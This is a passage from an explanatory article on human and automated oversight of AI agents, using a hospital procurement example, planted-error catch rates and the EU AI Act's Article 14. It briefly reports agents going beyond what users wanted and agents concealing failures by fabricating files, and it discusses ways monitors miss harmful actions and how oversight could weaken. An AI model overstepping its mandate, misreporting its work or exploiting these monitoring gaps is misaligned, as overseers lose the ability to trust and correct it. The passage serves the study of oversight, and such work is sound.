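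Automated checks also miss problems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of its check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The check's fast first filter had missed only 6.6% of those cases, but it had blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

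Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from that automated check's input so that they can't sway its decision. The check did worse in tests that included the agent's messages and the results of its commands. Human reviewers might similarly benefit from seeing the bids and figures before the agent's argument.

Even attentive reviewers have limited time. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that review becomes a formality once the volume of work stays above reviewers' capacity. Suppose the hospital's reviewers have time for 40 full checks a week and 60 reports need one. After ten weeks, 200 reports will be waiting. The reviewers could keep up by cutting each check from 15 minutes to 10, which is more tempting because it leaves no visible backlog. Academic peer review may already show this effect. About one in 20 papers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references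 that AI had probably invented.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, propose limiting each reviewer's load and tracking how long reviewers spend on each item. Counting approvals isn't enough. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of the payments company Stripe, whose agents reportedly produce more than 1,300 code changes a week for human review. That figure doesn't measure how closely anyone reads the changes or whether the review ever affects the outcome.

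### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

Anthropic's dangerous command was a planted error, a fault that someone inserts to see whether reviewers notice it. The hospital could remove the delivery charge from an otherwise sound report, wait for the reviewer's decision, and then restore the correct version before anyone acts on it. Because the hospital would know how many errors it had planted, it could calculate the share that reviewers catch. It can't do this with real errors, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed.

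Estimating the catch rate reliably takes many planted errors. If reviewers catch 20 of 40, the estimated rate is 50%, with a 95% interval from about 35% to 65%. At one planted error per reviewer per week, five reviewers would need eight weeks to cover 40 errors, and a single reviewer would need 40 weeks. The method is therefore better suited to evaluating a review procedure than to comparing individual reviewers.

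The catch rate estimate also makes random samples more useful. Sampling ten unflagged reports a week gives 520 a year. If reviewers find 6.5 errors among them and their catch rate with the full check is 0.5, the sample probably contained about 13 errors, or 2.5%. Without the catch rate, the hospital would think the risk signal missed half as many errors as it did.

The choice of planted errors strongly affects the result. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's scores for teaching videos. The researchers had deliberately made some of the scores wrong. The experts caught 44% of the wrong scores overall, but the rate was 29% for scores that were two points off and 55% for those four points off. They also objected to 10% of the correct scores. Experts who noticed an error didn't always act on it. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI's score was wrong, hardly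 more than the 17% where it was right.

The hospital could copy errors that its agents have made, but it only knows about the ones somebody found, which are probably easier to find than the ones everybody missed. Litvak points out that nobody knows how closely the 100 errors in the psychology papers match those in real papers. That test also didn't measure false alarms.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) proposes measuring false alarms along with the catch rate by pairing each altered case with an otherwise identical clean version. Any objection to the clean version is a false alarm. Lavinda tried this on a chatbot, using data from a chemistry laboratory. The chatbot noticed three of five alterations when asked neutrally to evaluate the results, and the other two after being told that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. People probably also look harder when they expect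 an error, so planting too many would make the catch rate look better than it is in normal work. Adding two planted errors to the hospital's 200 reports raises the share of wrong reports only from 5% to about 6%.

The hospital can't use planted errors to measure the agent's influence on decisions that have no wrong answer, such as how much weight to give price. For these, it could randomly assign the agent to argue for a weight of 70% or 50% in a few test reports, as in the experiment with analysts, and then see how often reviewers agree with the figure they got.

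Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the data to judge performance. A measure also becomes less informative once people try to improve their scores. Reviewers might learn to recognise the planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors as a signal that someone needs a break, a different task or more training.

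### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act names automation bias but doesn't require anyone to measure a catch rate. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable the people assigned to oversight to stay aware that they may rely on the output automatically or too much, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. Those people must also be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

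Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, and it didn't reliably protect the pilots and students in the cockpit experiments. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, also argues that the awareness duty will be hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers overlooks how design and context cause the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning in the manual, but the hospital decides how many reports each reviewer gets.

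For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 specifically requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. Two people who each catch half of the errors will together catch 75% if their mistakes are independent, but only 50% if they both accept the same convincing false matches.

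None of these rules applies yet. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way.

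Article 14 would probably never apply to the glove recommendation. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of Annex III fields. The rules probably would apply if the same hospital used an agent to rank job applicants.

### Can reviewing the output be enough?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents' errors "cannot be reliably caught by reviewing outputs alone". Agents can take costly or irreversible actions while they work, and nobody can test for all of these in advance because agents are meant to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions. People therefore have to supervise them as they run. But agents produce text and actions faster than anyone can review them, and long use of automation weakens the skills that a supervisor needs. The paper also describes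 a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, developers train on those approvals, and later agents produce more smooth-reading text.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that errors in AI-generated safety research may not resemble the human errors that reviewers know how to spot, and that training on human feedback favours work that looks correct to human judges.

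Others think a well-defined procedure can make review more than a formality. Reid and colleagues propose giving reviewers the authority to stop or reverse an agent's work, sorting reports by risk, and planting errors among the items awaiting approval. *The Age of AI Agents* proposes pausing an agent for human review at set points, such as when it moves to a new stage or produces unusual results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* rejects "keep a human in the loop" as too loose a standard, because the human may see too little, arrive too late, have no practical way to check, or lack the authority to stop the work.

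The two camps agree on more than their claims suggest, since Mitchell and colleagues also recommend recording a view first, reviewing work in batches and planting errors. They differ mainly on whether someone can judge an agent from its finished work. That depends partly on what the institution makes the agent hand over. Suppose a third firm, Cedar, also bid for the glove contract, but the agent couldn't open Cedar's file and never mentioned it. A reviewer could discover this from the purchasing system's list of all the bids received, but not by reading the report more carefully. A list made by the agent would be less reliable. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files, and suggest comparing an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions.

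A recommendation has no effect until someone signs the contract, so a review at the end is early enough. That review would be too late if the agent had already sent Birch's confidential prices to Alder, so actions like that need to be blocked or approved beforehand. But asking people for approval during the work doesn't ensure that they pay attention. Anthropic's testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands. Dissanayake and colleagues found that reviewers of finished code caught 39% of silent defects, so the evidence against relying on live supervision is at least as strong as the evidence against relying on a review of finished code.

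Records of how an agent worked may also become less informative. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts on how developers and others audit and monitor AI systems for *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute. The report concludes that current oversight depends on conditions that are likely to weaken. For example, today's models often reason in text that people can read, but future ones might reason in internal states that people can't. The report identifies more than 20 ways oversight could get worse.

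*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the report, states that existing methods largely work well for today's systems. The experts disagreed about whether hidden reasoning will take over, and about whether watching and blocking an agent's actions will be enough to prevent harm. Taylor (2026), introducing *Loss of Oversight* to other researchers, describes watching actions as a minimum that isn't sufficient by itself. It works when a harmful action plainly looks harmful, such as sending Birch's prices to a competitor, but it can miss one that doesn't, such as letting price count for 70%.

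The hospital's procedure should therefore rely as little as possible on the agent's account of its own reasoning. The bids, the delivery records and the purchasing system's list of bidders would be just as useful without that account.
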